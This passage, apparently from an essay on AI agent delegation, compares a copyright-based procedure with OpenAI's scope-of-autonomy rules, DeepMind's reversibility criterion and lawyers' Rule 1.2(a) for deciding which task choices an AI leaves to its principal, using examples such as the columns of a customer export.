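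Other rules handle the backups case better than the procedure, which had to borrow its condition on effects from agency law. OpenAI's scope of autonomy addresses the same problem before work begins, and the DeepMind researchers include reversibility from the start. The rule for lawyers, Rule 1.2(a), also protects reserved choices more simply, by listing them. An AI with a similar short list wouldn't need to guess whether choosing a charity expresses the owner's values.

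The copyright-based procedure mostly adds a way to find choices and settle the easy ones. "The columns" involve several choices. The accounting program may force some of the names, custom puts those names in the first row, and the manager may care only about which facts the file contains. A rule that treats the columns as one detail, or one means, gives all of these choices to either the principal or the AI. Looking at several levels of abstraction separates them, and it also helps the AI see that an apology's tone includes a decision about who takes the blame.

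A sceptic could drop copyright, take OpenAI's rules and add a lawyer's list of reserved decisions. This would give sensible answers in all three cases and be easier to explain to a manager. The main drawback is that the AI would have to weigh the harm a mistake could do against the trouble of asking for every gap it noticed. In the customer export, necessity and custom settled three of the eight choices without any such weighing. This is a modest advantage for copyright, and it depends on the AI correctly recognising what is necessary and what is customary.
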